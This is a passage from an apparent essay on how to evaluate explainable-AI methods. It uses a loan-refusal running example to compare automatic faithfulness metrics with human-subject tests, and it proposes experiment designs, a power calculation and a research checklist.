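Suppose the refused applicant's record wrongly includes a second missed payment. The attributions describe the lender's formula perfectly, so they score perfectly on faithfulness. Online workers who can see the formula can predict the score of 0, so the explanation also passes a human-grounded test. But the loan officer needs to notice that the refusal is wrong, and can't tell this from the attributions or the formula because the mistake is in the record.

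Experiments have found similar gaps between how explanations score on automatic measures and how much they help people. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested 200 people with explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Participants had to predict a simulated AI's decisions about artificial data, so they could not rely on prior knowledge. Some of the differences in correctness did not affect how well they predicted. A method that scores higher than another on faithfulness may therefore leave people no better informed.

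*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared automatic measures of counterfactuals with people's ratings and found only weak agreement, which varied a lot between datasets. Combining several measures did not reliably improve predictions of people's ratings, and often made them worse. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested Shapley-based explanations with analysts and found that better scores on standard measures were not associated with greater clarity or confidence. Analysts were less confident when explanations mentioned fewer inputs, although researchers commonly assume that shorter explanations are easier to understand. Both results concern people's opinions of explanations, which are also an unreliable guide to how well people do a task.

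*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed that success on a simplified task may not carry over to a real one. Asking people to predict a model's output, for instance, does not capture what users need explained or how they process an explanation, according to *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). A loan officer, for example, already has the model's output and needs to know whether to believe it. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) cites research in which realistic tests gave very different results from simplified ones.

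Sokol and Vogt suggest testing the algorithm that produces an explanation separately from the way software presents it to people. This could save a lot of work, since a bad chart can make a good algorithm look useless. They also argue that new counterfactual algorithms need only automatic tests, because other researchers have already tested counterfactuals thoroughly with people. Automatic measures agree only weakly with people's ratings of counterfactuals, which is a good reason to doubt this argument. People may do well with counterfactuals in general, but the automatic measures still have to identify the good ones.

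### Which properties matter for which use?

If no automatic measure is right for everything, researchers need to know which properties matter for each purpose. Liao and colleagues asked 35 researchers and data scientists who work on explainable AI to rate the importance of 12 properties for up to six purposes. Each expert considered one application, such as loans, hiring or medical diagnosis. The ratings differed significantly by purpose but not by application. The table gives the experts' average ratings out of 5 for some of the properties.

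| Property of the explanation | Improving a model | Auditing a model | Making decisions with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is faithful to the model | 4.61 | 4.54 | 4.14 |
| Covers everything the model uses | 3.67 | 4.37 | 3.11 |
| Stays consistent for similar cases | 4.27 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Conveys how certain the model is | 4.24 | 4.00 | 4.26 |
| Is open about its own limitations | 4.06 | 4.43 | 4.11 |
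| Is easy to understand | 3.94 | 3.49 | 3.97 |
| Can answer follow-up questions | 3.33 | 3.89 | 4.29 |

The importance of completeness varies most between uses. An auditor who overlooks one input may miss the proxy that causes a disparity, whereas an officer deciding about one applicant can ignore most of the model. The experts rated faithfulness highly for every purpose, which supports the field's habit of testing it. But they also wanted explanations to convey the model's uncertainty and the explanations' own limitations. Liao and colleagues point out that few methods do either, and they knew of no established way to measure whether an explanation conveys uncertainty.

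In a second survey, 32 online workers with investing experience considered five of the six situations. Their priorities for each purpose did not differ significantly from the experts', but overall they cared more about tailored explanations, which the experts rated near the bottom.

These ratings are opinions from small samples, and the earlier experiments on trust showed that people can prefer designs that help them less. The ratings are a reasonable guide to what to test first but cannot replace the tests. Contesting a decision was not one of the six situations, so the survey is of little use to the refused applicant.

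### Matching a test to each use

Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, recommend testing whether an explanation helps people do something rather than whether it makes them trust the model. They argue that trust should develop as people use a system that works. Explanations designed to increase trust directly could lead people to trust the system more than it deserves.

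In a standard experiment, everyone does the same task with the same model, but a randomly chosen group gets no explanation. If the groups' results don't differ significantly, the explanation has failed. Where possible, researchers should also measure how well the people and the model each perform alone. If the model performs best alone, it may be better to automate the task than to provide explanations.

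The table adapts this design to three uses at the lender.

| | Debugging | Bias auditing | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Developers examine several networks, some with a planted fault | Auditors examine several models, some of which disadvantage a group through a proxy | Loan officers accept or reject recommendations, some of them wrong |
| What researchers measure | Causes correctly identified, false alarms, and accuracy on new data after repairs | Proxies correctly identified, and sound models wrongly condemned | Acceptance of right advice, acceptance of wrong advice, and final accuracy |
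| Comparison group | Developers with the same data and the same time for ordinary error analysis | Auditors with approval rates and each group's average for every input | Officers who see the recommendation and the model's confidence |
| Failure | Developers find no more causes, or raise so many false alarms that they save no time | Auditors do no better than with the averages, or clear more biased models | Officers become no better at telling right advice from wrong |

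For debugging, Davis and colleagues suggest that researchers first agree on why a model made each mistake in a set, then see whether participants can work out the reasons. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly describe a test that also covers the repair. Medical experts correct a model that classifies tumours, with or without explanations, and researchers retrain the model on the corrections and test it on new images. This is a better measure of success, because a developer can name the right cause and still fail to fix it. However, in the suggested design, each expert sees 20 images, and the model is wrong on only three of them so that the experts don't lose trust in it. Catching one more mistake would raise an expert's success rate by 33 percentage points, so the researchers would need many experts.

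For auditing, Stumpf and colleagues prioritize the auditor's understanding of the system and explanations that are faithful, stable and cover as many cases as possible. They also list the auditor's trust in the system. This is a strange measure of success, since an auditor who ends up distrusting a biased model has done the job well. They conclude that auditing needs kinds of explanation the field does not yet provide. For example, the usual methods cannot show whether a decision process is fair in itself, or whether applicants received enough information about it.

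For trust, Davis and colleagues would measure the accuracy of people's final decisions. Accuracy alone is not enough, because it can rise while people get worse at telling right advice from wrong, as the worked example in the section on trust showed.

Adding a group that receives plausible but wrong explanations would make these experiments more reliable. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) argues that most explanations make users more satisfied, whether or not they are any good, so beating no explanation proves little if satisfaction is the measure. Measuring performance avoids much of this problem, but people might also do better just because an explanation makes them slow down. If wrong explanations help as much as right ones, the benefit doesn't come from their content.

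The other change is to decide in advance how large a benefit would be worth having. Suppose explanations raise the share of faults that developers find from 50% to 60%, and each developer looks for one fault. With 30 developers in each group, an experiment has about a 12% chance of detecting the improvement. It would need about 385 in each group for an 80% chance. Under the rule from Davis and colleagues, researchers running the smaller experiment would usually reject an explanation that works.

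### A checklist for new research

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field has worked in the wrong order, by developing methods before deciding what they are for. They propose that researchers and reviewers check five things:

1. The paper defines precisely what it is trying to explain, for what use and for whom.
2. An experiment could prove its main claim wrong.
3. It tests faithfulness in a way that fits its objective, and does not rely on pictures that look convincing.
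4. It describes a concrete use, not a vague benefit such as "helps trust".
5. It tests the explanation in the intended setting with the intended users, or uses a substitute that researchers have validated for that task.

Counterfactuals are their main example of a precise objective, but satisfying the first item guarantees little. As the previous section showed, a counterfactual can meet its definition exactly and still be impossible to act on, or fail to reveal an error in the record. The fifth item would catch these problems, but satisfying it requires the most resources.

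Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that foundations are premature. If many existing methods are broken, building a theory on them would waste time, and researchers should discard them and try something else. They reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and ways of testing, not theorems about today's methods. This is a good answer, because researchers need tests to know which methods to discard, and they can count how many wrong refusals a loan officer catches without a theory of explanation.

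Another objection is that quick empirical work brings faster progress and helps practitioners now. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that strong foundations would produce larger and more lasting advances in the long run. This reply is weaker because they offer no evidence for it. Doshi-Velez and Kim made a similar appeal in 2017, but most researchers kept proposing methods, so nobody knows how much faster the field would have progressed if they had listened. Quick work and careful testing are also compatible. For example, AuditBench, which compares tools for finding hidden behaviour in language models, needed a clear task and a fair comparison but not a formal definition of explanation.

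The history of deep learning seems to support the objection, since engineers built successful networks long before anyone could explain why they worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that those engineers could see predictions becoming measurably more accurate, while explainability research has no comparable sign of progress. This is their most convincing argument, but it supports better tests more than better definitions, since agreement on how to measure progress let deep learning advance without a theory.

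Moshkovitz and colleagues ask, as an open problem, what the explainability equivalent would be of ImageNet, the collection of labelled images that researchers used to compare vision models. They also reject a single benchmark for tests with people, because the details depend on the task and the users. The evidence fits the second position better. Measuring how well an explanation helps developers find faults would not show whether it helps a loan officer reject bad advice, so each use needs its own benchmark. The benchmark for developers will probably come first, because researchers can plant faults in a model and already know the right answers.
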